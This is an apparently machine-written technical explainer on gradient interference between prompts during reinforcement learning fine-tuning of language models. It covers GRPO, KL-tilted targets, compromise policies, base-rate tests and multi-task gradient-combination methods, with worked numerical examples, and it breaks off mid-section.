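# Gradient interference across prompts during reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

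## How one network is trained by reinforcement on many prompts

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called a reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. A training set may hold tens of thousands of prompts, and training on each one changes the same parameters, so an adjustment that raises the success rate on one prompt can lower it on another. Researchers use the term "interference" for the effect that training on one prompt has on performance on another. Much of their vocabulary comes from multi-task learning, the study of single networks that learn several tasks at once.

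Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The model must answer 0 or 1 to each of two prompts, and the right answer is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B. The model has two parameters. It receives prompt A as the pair of numbers (1, −0.1) and prompt B as (1, 0.1), multiplies each number by the matching parameter, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of answering 1. At the start it answers A correctly about 86% of the time and B about 10% of the time. Rewarding correct answers to B changes the parameters to make the answer 1 more probable. Because the two inputs are nearly the same, the direction of change that most improves B is almost exactly the one that most increases the probability of 1 on A, where 1 is wrong.

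### Policy and reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The base model, π₀, is the model before reinforcement learning.

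A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code. It is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A learned reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which estimates how much people would prefer a response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, associates learned rewards with style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and verifiable rewards with subjects where a program can check correctness.

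*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. An early reinforcement learning stage used only reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards. A later stage covered all kinds of requests and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, so mathematics problems and chat requests changed the same parameters under different scoring rules.

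### The policy gradient and GRPO

The gradient of an objective is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. For a single prompt the simplest objective is the expected reward, which for a 0-or-1 reward is just the probability of a correct response. The optimizer cannot differentiate the checking program, but it does not need to. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so

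∇J(x) = Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = E[ r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all responses and E is the average over responses that the policy itself generates. The right-hand side is something one can estimate: sample some responses, score them, and average. Each term contains the direction that makes one response more probable, multiplied by that response's reward. This is the policy gradient.

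These gradient estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, one with a negative advantage becomes less probable, and one with zero advantage causes no update. Supervised fine-tuning instead raises the probability of responses supplied from outside the model, all with the same positive weight.

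*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which many of the experiments on interference use. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose that two responses in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (GRPO also limits how far several updates on the same batch can move a response's probability. The limit has no effect on the first update.)

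If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) states as a lemma that a group with identical rewards has no reward-driven gradient. A prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts yields an all-wrong group of eight about 92% of the time. Even with the 64 responses per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, all would be wrong about 53% of the time. A prompt that the policy solves half the time almost never produces a group with identical rewards.

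Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, because the deviation there is small. With large groups, a prompt with a 2% success rate gets about 3.6 times the multiplier of a prompt with a 50% success rate. Some recipes omit the division for this reason, although omitting it gives less weight to the rare success on a hard problem.

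An optimizer rarely updates the network on one prompt. It takes a batch of prompts, computes a prompt gradient for each, and moves the parameters along the average:

g(batch) = [ g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_B) ] / B.

When the prompt gradients are averaged, components that have the same sign across prompts remain, while components with opposite signs partly or fully cancel. The resulting update does not show that any cancellation occurred.

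### The KL penalty and the best policy for one prompt

Reward alone is often a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy which only maximizes reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however narrow or repetitive the result. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base model:

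J(x) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for departing from the base model.

For one prompt taken alone, this objective has an exact solution, the tilted target:

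π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's base-model probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π∗, so π∗ maximizes the objective. The divergence KL(π ‖ π∗) is called the gap to target, and β times this gap is the amount by which a policy's objective on that prompt falls below its maximum.

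Take a prompt with three possible responses, two of them correct, and let β be 0.5.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The products sum to Z = 2.92. The chance of a correct response rises from 30% to 76%. The second response stays twice as probable as the third, as in the base model, because the two have equal rewards. The target scores about 0.54 on the penalized objective, against 0.30 for the base model. A policy that always gave the second response would get the full reward but score only 0.20, because the penalty would cancel most of it.

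The formula assumes that each prompt can have its own distribution, with nothing connecting π∗(·|x) to π∗(·|x′). Training, however, uses one set of parameters to maximize the average of J(x) over prompts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) treat each mathematics problem as a separate decision problem with its own reward function, with one policy for all of them. Korbak and colleagues note that even a single target may lie outside the distributions that a given network can represent. With many prompts, there may also be no parameter setting that reaches every target at once. Training can then at best settle on a compromise policy, where the weighted prompt gradients sum to zero although the individual gradients need not be zero.

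How far this picture applies to current practice depends on whether a run has a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used one, with a coefficient of 0.04, but Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now turn it off. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to give the policy more room to improve, and says that training stays stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because the policy and a reference copy did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without a penalty collapsed on tasks with a sparse reward at the end, and its error grew during training. The penalty in that comparison tied the policy to the recent version that had generated the data, not to a base model, so the result is evidence about stability more than about the tilted target.

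When β is exactly zero, the target is no longer unique. In the example above, any division of probability between the two correct responses would earn the full reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted target approaches a division of two thirds to one third, which is the base model restricted to correct responses. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that policy-gradient training with 0-or-1 rewards finds this solution, the one nearest the base model, even without a penalty. The result requires a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition, so for a run without a penalty the tilted target is a reference point rather than a prediction.

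### How a step on one prompt changes another

Let g(x) be the prompt gradient for x, and suppose that the optimizer takes a step of size η along it. The parameters θ become θ + η g(x). For a small step, the change in any smooth function is approximately the inner product of the step with the function's own gradient. (The inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) Applied to the objective on another prompt x′, this gives

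J(x′, θ + η g(x)) ≈ J(x′, θ) + η ⟨ g(x), g(x′) ⟩.

A step on x thus changes the objective on x′ by η times the inner product of the two prompt gradients, with an error of order η². Interference is positive when this product is positive. A negative product is a gradient conflict, in which the step on x lowers the objective on x′. Because the product is symmetric, a step on x′ with the same η would lower the objective on x by the same amount, to first order.

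In the two-parameter model the product is about −0.011. A step with η = 1 on prompt B raises the success rate on B by about 0.8 percentage points and lowers the rate on A by about 1.1 points. The rate on A falls more than the rate on B rises because A has the larger gradient at that point.

Nguyen and colleagues write the same expansion for single responses. The change in the log-probability of a response y′ to x′ is η times the advantage of the sampled response y, times the inner product of the two log-probability gradients. Suppose a wrong response to one problem resembles a right response to another, so their gradients point the same way. The wrong response has a negative advantage, and penalizing it also makes the right one less probable.

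The expansion describes one small step along the plain gradient. Real runs take hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change as the parameters move. Most runs also use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. The first-order effect on x′ then depends on the inner product of g(x′) with the rescaled update, which can differ in sign from the inner product with the plain gradient.

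Inner products mix direction with length, so researchers often divide the lengths out. The cosine similarity of two gradients is

cos( g(x), g(x′) ) = ⟨ g(x), g(x′) ⟩ / ( |g(x)| |g(x′)| ).

The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For prompts A and B it is −0.98. In a large network, a value near zero is the natural starting assumption, since two random directions among d parameters typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, or 0.0006 for 2.6 million parameters. Barakat and colleagues trained roughly that many parameters in one experiment on a model of 1.5 billion, using low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices that modify a network whose original weights stay fixed. A cosine over adapter parameters describes the updates that such a run can make, and it may differ from the cosine over all the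 weights.

### Conflict, imbalance and negative transfer

Gradient imbalance occurs when one prompt or domain (a group of prompts of one kind, such as code) has much longer gradients than another and so dominates the average. It can occur without gradient conflict, which depends on the gradients' directions at one setting of the parameters, and conflict can occur without imbalance. For example, if two prompts' gradients are perpendicular, a step along one does not lower the other prompt's expected reward, to first order. But if one gradient is ten times as long as the other, it makes up almost all of the shared step, and the prompt with the shorter gradient improves slowly.

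When both prompts contribute to a step, which one gets worse depends on the lengths of their gradients and can't be predicted from the cosine alone, which here is −0.98. Prompt A's gradient has length 0.12 and prompt B's has length 0.09. A step of η = 1 along their average raises the success rate on A, which the model already answers correctly 86% of the time, by about 0.2 percentage points. The same step lowers the success rate on B, which the model mostly gets wrong, by about 0.1 percentage points.

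Negative transfer is a worse final result on a task after training with other tasks than after training on it alone. To find it, one has to train both ways and compare. No measurement of gradients at a single moment can replace that comparison, as the two-parameter model makes plain. The cosine between A and B depends only on the two inputs, so it is −0.98 at every parameter setting. Even so, the model can solve both prompts. With the first parameter at 0 and the second at 50, it answers each correctly more than 99% of the time. If both parameters start at zero, a small averaged step improves A and B together, though at about a hundredth of the rate that a step on either one alone would give it. Near-total conflict makes learning very slow in this case and does not prevent it. (Remedies such as gradient surgery, which edits conflicting gradients before averaging, act on the direction and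 so may or may not change the final result.)

A loss can also occur without any demonstrated conflict. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code. Its accuracy on science questions rose from 34.9% to 43.2% after training on a mix of the four domains, and to 48.5% after training on science alone. Mixed training helped, but less than training on science alone, so it still counts as negative transfer by the definition above. They suggest gradient imbalance as a possible cause of the smaller gains from mixed training in general, but don't investigate further. The amount of training is another possible cause, since a run that sees fewer science problems would do worse on science even if the domains never interfered.

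### pass@1 and pass@k

The size of a loss also depends on the measure. If p(x) is the probability that one response to x is correct, pass@1 is the average of p(x) over prompts, the plain success rate. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct:

pass@k = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ.

A prompt with a success rate of 10% contributes 0.10 to pass@1 and 0.65 to pass@10. Pass@k at high k therefore measures how many problems the policy can still solve, including those it rarely solves.

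Some training methods maximize pass@k directly. Barakat and colleagues give the gradient for one prompt as the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p(x))ᵏ⁻¹. This multiplier changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so maximizing pass@k changes the prompts' relative weights without changing the angle between any two prompts' gradients. For k = 10, the multiplier is about 3.9 on prompt B and less than one millionth on prompt A.

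The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 40% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Average pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while average pass@10 falls from 0.99 to 0.50.

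## Theory: the policy that competing prompts settle on

A shared network has to approximate many tilted targets with one set of parameters. On each prompt, the penalized objective falls short of its maximum, β log Z(x), by β times the gap to target:

J(x) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π∗(·|x) ).

If prompt x has weight w(x) in training, and the weights sum to one, then

Σ w(x) J(x) = constant − β Σ w(x) KL( π(·|x) ‖ π∗(·|x) ).

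Joint training therefore minimizes the weighted average of the prompts' gaps to target.

Korbak and colleagues derive the single-prompt identity through Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tilted target as the posterior. They argue that this view separates choosing the wrong target from approximating the right target badly. Interference is a failure of the second kind, because a shared network can fail to match its targets even when every reward is correct.

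The KL divergence here is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. It penalizes the policy only modestly for dropping one of several good responses. If a target divides its probability equally between two responses and the policy always gives the first, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The forward KL, which averages over the target's responses, is infinite.

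The weighted prompt gradients sum to zero at the resulting compromise policy, so in multi-task learning terms the policy is Pareto stationary. If the policy reaches every target, each gradient is zero. Otherwise, nonzero gradients may be cancelling each other.

### Prompts that the network cannot tell apart

The compromise has an exact form when the network gives several prompts the same response distribution, before training and throughout it. One distribution π then has to serve all of them, and the joint objective becomes the expected value of the average reward r̄(y) = Σ w(x) r(x,y), minus the usual penalty. That is the objective for a single prompt with reward r̄, so its solution is

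π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r̄(y)/β ).

The compromise policy is the base model tilted by the average reward, or equivalently the weighted geometric mean of the separate targets, rescaled to sum to one. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) similarly describe a single tilted target as a "logarithmic pooling" of the base model with a distribution built from the rewards.

The right answer is again 0 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, but the base model now gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The target probability of answer 1 is 0.731 on B and 0.269 on A. The model has a single parameter z, the log-odds of answer 1 on both prompts. If p is the probability of answer 1, the gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − z) for B and p(1 − p)(−1 − z) for A. The weighted gradients cancel at z = 0 when the prompts have equal weight, and at z = 0.5 when B has three times the weight of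 A.

| Weights, B to A | Probability of answer 1 | Gap on B (nats) | Gap on A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.622 | 0.028 | 0.273 |
| B only | 0.731 | 0 | 0.462 |

When the prompts have equal weights, the compromise policy is the base model. The average reward would stay flat for the whole run, even though each prompt's gradient has a length of 0.25.

When the penalty is weak, the policy gradient turns small differences in average reward into large differences in probability, so a small majority of the training weight can decide the outcome almost completely. Suppose the weights are 60% on B and 40% on A, and β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The average rewards of the two answers differ by 0.2, so the logit is 0.2/0.04 = 5 and the model gives answer 1 with a probability of 0.993. The gap is 0.13 nats on B and 24.8 on A. Minimizing the forward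 KL instead would give the arithmetic mean of the targets, a probability of about 0.60.

### Prompts that the network can tell apart

A network can usually distinguish between real prompts, so the two-parameter model gives them different inputs, (1, 0.1) for B and (1, −0.1) for A. Both parameters start at zero, which gives the base probability of 0.5 on each prompt. The penalty has no gradient at the base model, so the initial prompt gradients are 0.25 × (1, 0.1) for B and 0.25 × (−1, 0.1) for A. Their cosine is −0.98, close to the −1 of the one-logit model.

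The outcome is different, however, because the parameter values 0 and 10 produce exactly the logits that the targets require, 1 on B and −1 on A. Both gaps and both prompt gradients are zero there. As in the version without a penalty, near-total conflict slows training but does not force a compromise at the end.

Training is slow because the two parameters affect the logits very unequally. Raising the first parameter by one unit raises both logits by 1, while raising the second by one unit moves them 0.1 each in opposite directions. Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as a parameter moves, grows with the square of the parameter's effect on the logits. At the start, it is 0.25 along the first parameter and 0.0025 along the second, which separates the prompts. With equal weights and a step size of 1, the model needs about 284 steps to move B's logit halfway to its target, compared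 with three when training on B alone.

A negative cosine between prompt gradients midway through a run can therefore precede either ending. The sizes of the individual prompt gradients late in training are more informative. If they stay well above zero while their weighted sum vanishes, the run has reached a compromise. Estimating these sizes requires many responses per prompt, because sampling noise can make a measured gradient nonzero even when the true gradient is zero.

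Experiments are needed to tell whether a large language model resembles the one-logit case or the two-parameter case, because parameter count does not settle it. A model with billions of parameters can probably separate tens of thousands of training prompts, but a direction that separates two similar prompts may have so little curvature that a run of a few hundred steps hardly moves along it. The result of such a run would look much the same as if the model could not separate the two prompts at all.

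### Spillover onto prompts outside the batch

The sum over gaps includes only the prompts sampled in training. Let a third prompt, C, have the same base distribution as A and B but no reward, so that its target is the base model. In the one-logit model, training on B alone raises the probability of answer 1 from 0.5 to 0.731 on both B and C. This is B's target, but it is 0.111 nats from C's. The KL penalty does not prevent the change on C, because the training algorithm computes the penalty only on responses to sampled prompts. If C were in the batch with the same weight as B, the average reward for answer 1 would be one half and the compromise would be 0.622, which is 0.030 nats from C's target and 0.028 nats from B's.

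Extra capacity alone does not remove this spillover. In the two-parameter model, training on B alone moves the parameters only along B's input. When B reaches its target, A is at 0.727, and a prompt C with the input (1, 0) is at 0.729. The model has a parameter that could separate the prompts, but the gradient on B barely moves it. Only samples from A or C would move it much.

Spillover can also help. When Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, science accuracy rose from 34.9% to 42.5%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the distance a model moves on a new task predicts how much it forgets of older skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the base and trained models,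 measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence, it accounted for 96%.

The one-logit model reproduces this relation trivially, since B and C move by the same 0.111 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues also looked at single training steps in the image classifier and found that steps that moved the policy further on the new task tended to align more closely with the gradient that increases the loss on the old one. This correlation links forgetting to gradient direction, but they say they still don't know the mechanism by which larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge.

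### A test against the base rate

Computing the gap to target for a real prompt would require the probabilities of all possible responses. With a 0-or-1 reward, however, the success rate alone gives a lower bound. Let p₀ be the base model's success rate on a prompt. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/β), so the target success rate is

p∗ = p₀ e^(1/β) / ( 1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(1/β) ).

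A trained prompt's target success rate is never below its base rate, p₀. If its success rate has fallen below p₀, it has therefore missed its target, and we can tell this without knowing anything about the other prompts.

For p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the target success rate is 0.451. A policy with a success rate of 0.05 is at least 0.41 nats from the target policy, and it is that close only if it has kept the base model's proportions among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. The base model is 0.29 nats from the target, so training has moved this policy farther away.

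A prompt's success rate is always at least as large as its penalized objective J(x), because the KL penalty cannot be negative. At the start of training the penalty is zero, so both equal the base rate p₀. If the success rate later falls below p₀, training must have lowered J(x), which small enough exact gradient steps on that prompt would never do.

The test works in one direction only, because a policy can pass it without reaching the target. A policy that raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 passes but is still 0.14 nats from the target. The test also applies only to prompts in the training set. A held-out prompt may fall below its base rate through spillover, since its gap was never part of the sum used in joint training. The reported falls below base-model coverage on mathematics benchmarks mostly concern test problems, so this second limit applies to most of them.

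Measurement error can be mistaken for a failure. A fall from 10% to 5% is twice its standard error with about 220 responses from each model, but barely more than one standard error with 64. Across thousands of prompts, many rates will appear to fall by chance, and roughly half would if training had changed nothing. Choosing prompts for their high measured base rates makes this worse, because some of those rates were high by luck. Re-estimating the base rates from new base-model responses removes that bias.

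### What a fall below the base rate can mean

A confirmed fall in one prompt's success rate does not prove that the prompts are incompatible. In the two-parameter model with three times as much weight on B as on A, training first moves the policy quickly along the shared direction, towards the one-logit compromise, and the success rate on A drops from 0.50 to 0.39 within 14 steps. The policy then slowly separates the two prompts. A regains its base rate after about 210 steps and continues towards 0.731. A run stopped at step 100 would leave A below its base rate because of other prompts' gradients, even though a longer run would reach both targets.

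Slow optimization can also leave a single prompt short of its target. In the one-logit model, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 250 times smaller at a success rate of 0.001 than at 0.5. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) describes the problem more generally. For softmax policies with entropy regularization (a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution), the constant that links the size of the gradient to the distance from the optimum can be exponentially small, so a policy may be far from its optimum and have almost no gradient. When a prompt is trained alone, slow optimization explains why its success rate stays below the target, but not why it would fall below the base rate, since small steps along the exact gradient only raise J(x).

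Sampling noise can cause either. At a success rate of 10%, for example, 43% of groups of eight responses are all wrong and give no reward signal. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models the average reward during training as a damped oscillator driven by noise. The variance of the reward around its resting point is inversely proportional to the group size. The fitted curves match the training rewards of three language models with R² of at least 0.91. The oscillator model also predicts growing oscillations when the policy that generates the responses is refreshed too rarely for the learning rate, although Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this only in a small exact model. The oscillator model describes the whole policy by one average success rate, which is exact for separate logits and approximate for deep networks, so it cannot represent the success rate rising on one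 prompt while falling on another.

A mismatch between the training reward and accuracy is easier to rule out. If the reward includes a length or format term, reward can rise while accuracy falls, and the formula for p∗ no longer applies. The penalty alone cannot guarantee that accuracy stays at or above the base rate on every prompt, because it is part of the same weighted sum as the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues report that neither the penalty nor clipping prevents negative interference in practice.

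### What GRPO settles on

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the policy that training settles on, even with only one prompt. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, the division acts like reducing the penalty's strength from β to β times the standard deviation of the reward. With a 0-or-1 reward and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The effective penalty therefore shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%.

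Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turns this into a recursion. Each round takes the success rate p of the previous policy, computes the advantages from it, and solves the penalized objective exactly. The new success rate p′ satisfies

log( p′/(1 − p′) ) = log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + 1/( β √(p(1 − p) + ε) ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed point is a success rate that the recursion reproduces. There may be several, and local convergence to one of them depends on β. Since the added term is always positive, every fixed point lies above the base rate.

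There is a further difference in GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it. Its penalty is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀), but Vojnovic and Yun show that, when the current policy has generated the responses, the penalty has the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two distributions exchanged. The resulting policy is no longer an exponential tilt. It multiplies each base probability by 1/(1 − a/β), where a is the response's expected advantage. For a question with one right and one wrong answer they solve this in closed form. With p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the versions settle at very different success rates:

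| Objective | Success rate reached |
|---|---|
| Tilted target | 0.451 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.585 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.838 |
| GRPO advantages with the exact KL penalty (Mroueh) | above 0.999 |

With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 and very large groups, the right answer would end with a probability of at least 0.998, however rare it was in the base model, as long as its probability there was not zero. A GRPO run whose policy differs from the tilted target may therefore have optimized its own objective correctly. Under all of these changes, though, the right answer's final probability should still be no lower than its base rate, so the base-rate test is more robust than a comparison with any particular target.

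Both analyses let each prompt's distribution change freely. Mroueh treats the shared network as a source of error. If the approximation errors over all rounds add up to δ, the success rate ends within 2δ of the fixed point. δ would include interference as well as sampling and optimization error, and the bound does not separate them.

In an experiment with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and β = 0.1, GRPO on grade-school mathematics raised average accuracy on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the recursion predicts a success rate of almost 1 on any question that the base model solved at least once in 50 attempts. The success rate rose quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the base model never solved. The average distance from the predicted fixed points shrank during training, then levelled off above zero. Mroueh attributes the remaining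 distance to computational and statistical error. Imperfect generalization could also explain it, since these were test questions, and the experiment included no single-prompt runs that could isolate the effect of interference.

### When the penalty shrinks to zero

At β = 0.04, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e²⁵, about 72 billion. Even a prompt that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts then has a target failure rate of about 1.4 in 100 million. As β approaches zero, β times the gap approaches the failure rate, 1 − p, so minimizing the average gap becomes equivalent to maximizing average pass@1. That objective does not reward keeping a small chance of success on every prompt, so pass@k at high k may fall.

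The training algorithm can change this trade between prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms, without a penalty, maximize the average of an increasing function of p. The function is p itself for the plain policy gradient, close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO, and close to log p for rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct responses and averages over them. All of these functions have the same optimum if there is one prompt, or if the policy is flexible enough to solve every prompt. Davis and Recht write that the effect is hard to guess when there are several prompts.

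In the one-logit model, when B has three times the weight of A and the penalty is removed, the plain policy gradient and the arcsine objective both push the probability of answer 1 to 1, so the model never solves A. With the logarithmic objective, the probability settles at 0.75, which leaves A with a success rate of 25% and a pass@10 of 0.94 instead of zero. The two prompts conflict equally in all three cases, and only the weighting of their gradients differs.

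Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training without a penalty leads to the fully correct policy closest to the base model, as measured by KL(π ‖ π₀). Their proof treats training as repeating two steps. The first keeps only the correct responses, which gives the always-correct distribution nearest to the current policy. The second fits the policy to that distribution as closely as the available family of policies allows.

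The theorem's conditions are demanding. The version in the main text requires the family of policies to be convex (closed under mixtures), while the detailed version in the appendix requires it to be e-flat (closed under normalized geometric averages). The family must also contain a policy that is always correct, and the errors in the fitting operation must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks need not meet the e-flat condition either.

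The fitting condition can fail even when the family is as flexible as possible. In the earlier example, the prompt has a wrong response with base probability 0.70 and two correct ones with 0.20 and 0.10. If each response has its own logit, a plain gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the response's current probability, so the more probable correct response gains faster. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, that response is 14 times as probable as the other, whereas the closest solution would keep the original ratio of 2 to 1. The condition fails here because one gradient step is far from a complete fit, and the errors add up without limit.

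Natural policy gradient, by contrast, rescales the step to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), with separate logits the policy stays equal to the starting policy multiplied by an exponential of accumulated value. For a single scored response, training without a penalty therefore passes through the tilted targets in sequence, with 1/β equal to the total step size so far.

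The image-classifier experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues fits a weaker version of their claim, since reinforcement learning apparently favored solutions near the initial policy but did not reach the nearest one. The network had to label handwritten digits by parity, so any even digit was a correct label for an even one. Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the initial policy than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, and it forgot less about a second task, recognizing items of clothing. But supervised training on labels drawn from the correct distribution closest to the initial policy forgot even less.

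With several prompts, the theorem's most important requirement is that an always-correct policy exists. Under a single logit, no policy answers both A and B correctly, so there is no closest solution and the theorem does not apply. The prompt weights and the algorithm's function of p determine the result instead.

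## Theory: gradient conflict in multi-task learning

The policy that joint training reaches depends on each prompt's weight and can also depend on how the optimizer combines the prompts' gradients. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers in multi-task learning proposed many ways of combining gradients and tested them mostly on image networks with two to 40 tasks and on simulated robot arms. Their definitions and algebra apply unchanged to language models. The experiments are of historical interest, because the networks were small and more careful comparisons later failed to reproduce several of the gains. Those researchers minimized losses, so their descent directions correspond to ascent directions here.

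### Pareto-stationary points

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) treats the tasks of one network as separate objectives without assigning them fixed relative weights. One parameter setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A setting that no other setting dominates is Pareto optimal, and the objective values of all such settings form the Pareto front.

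A gradient method can check only a local version of this condition. If gᵢ is the gradient of task i, a setting is Pareto stationary when there are weights λᵢ ≥ 0, summing to one, such that

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ_K g_K = 0.

When such weights exist, no small step raises every objective at once, to first order.

Multi-task problems usually have many Pareto-stationary points because the definition does not fix the task weights, and each choice of weights has its own stationary points. These points typically form a curve for two tasks and a surface for three. In the one-logit model with β = 1, where prompt B's target has a logit of 1 and prompt A's a logit of −1, the weighted gradients cancel where z equals B's weight minus A's. As B's weight goes from 0 to 1, that point moves from −1 to 1, so every z in this range is Pareto stationary. Which one a run reaches depends on where it starts and how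 it combines the gradients.

Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but as Sener and Koltun note, a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose a policy never answers one prompt correctly, so the reward gradient on that prompt is zero. Putting all the weight on that prompt makes the weighted sum of gradients zero, so the policy is Pareto stationary even if it could still improve on the other prompts.

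### Four ways to combine conflicting gradients

Suppose two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2 and their cosine is −0.89. The plain average is (−0.5, 0.5). To first order, a step along this average changes task 1's objective by −0.5 and task 2's by +1.5 per unit of step size. Task 1 gets worse because the gradients conflict and g₂ is more than twice as long as g₁.

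**The minimum-norm method.** Désidéri introduced the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, in 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients and takes the shortest. For two tasks, the weight on g₁ is

λ = ⟨ g₂ − g₁, g₂ ⟩ / |g₂ − g₁|²,

cut off at 0 and 1. Here λ is 7/10, which gives 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₂ = (0.1, 0.3), and both objectives rise by 0.1. They rise equally for a geometric reason. If d is the shortest average, moving slightly from d towards any gᵢ cannot shorten it, and this implies ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ ≥ |d|². Every task therefore gains at least the squared length of d, and the tasks with positive weight gain exactly that. If the shortest average is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops.

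**Gradient surgery.** Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. It compares each task's gradient with the other tasks' gradients in random order. Whenever the inner product is negative, it removes the component that opposes the other gradient:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − ( ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / |gⱼ|² ) gⱼ.

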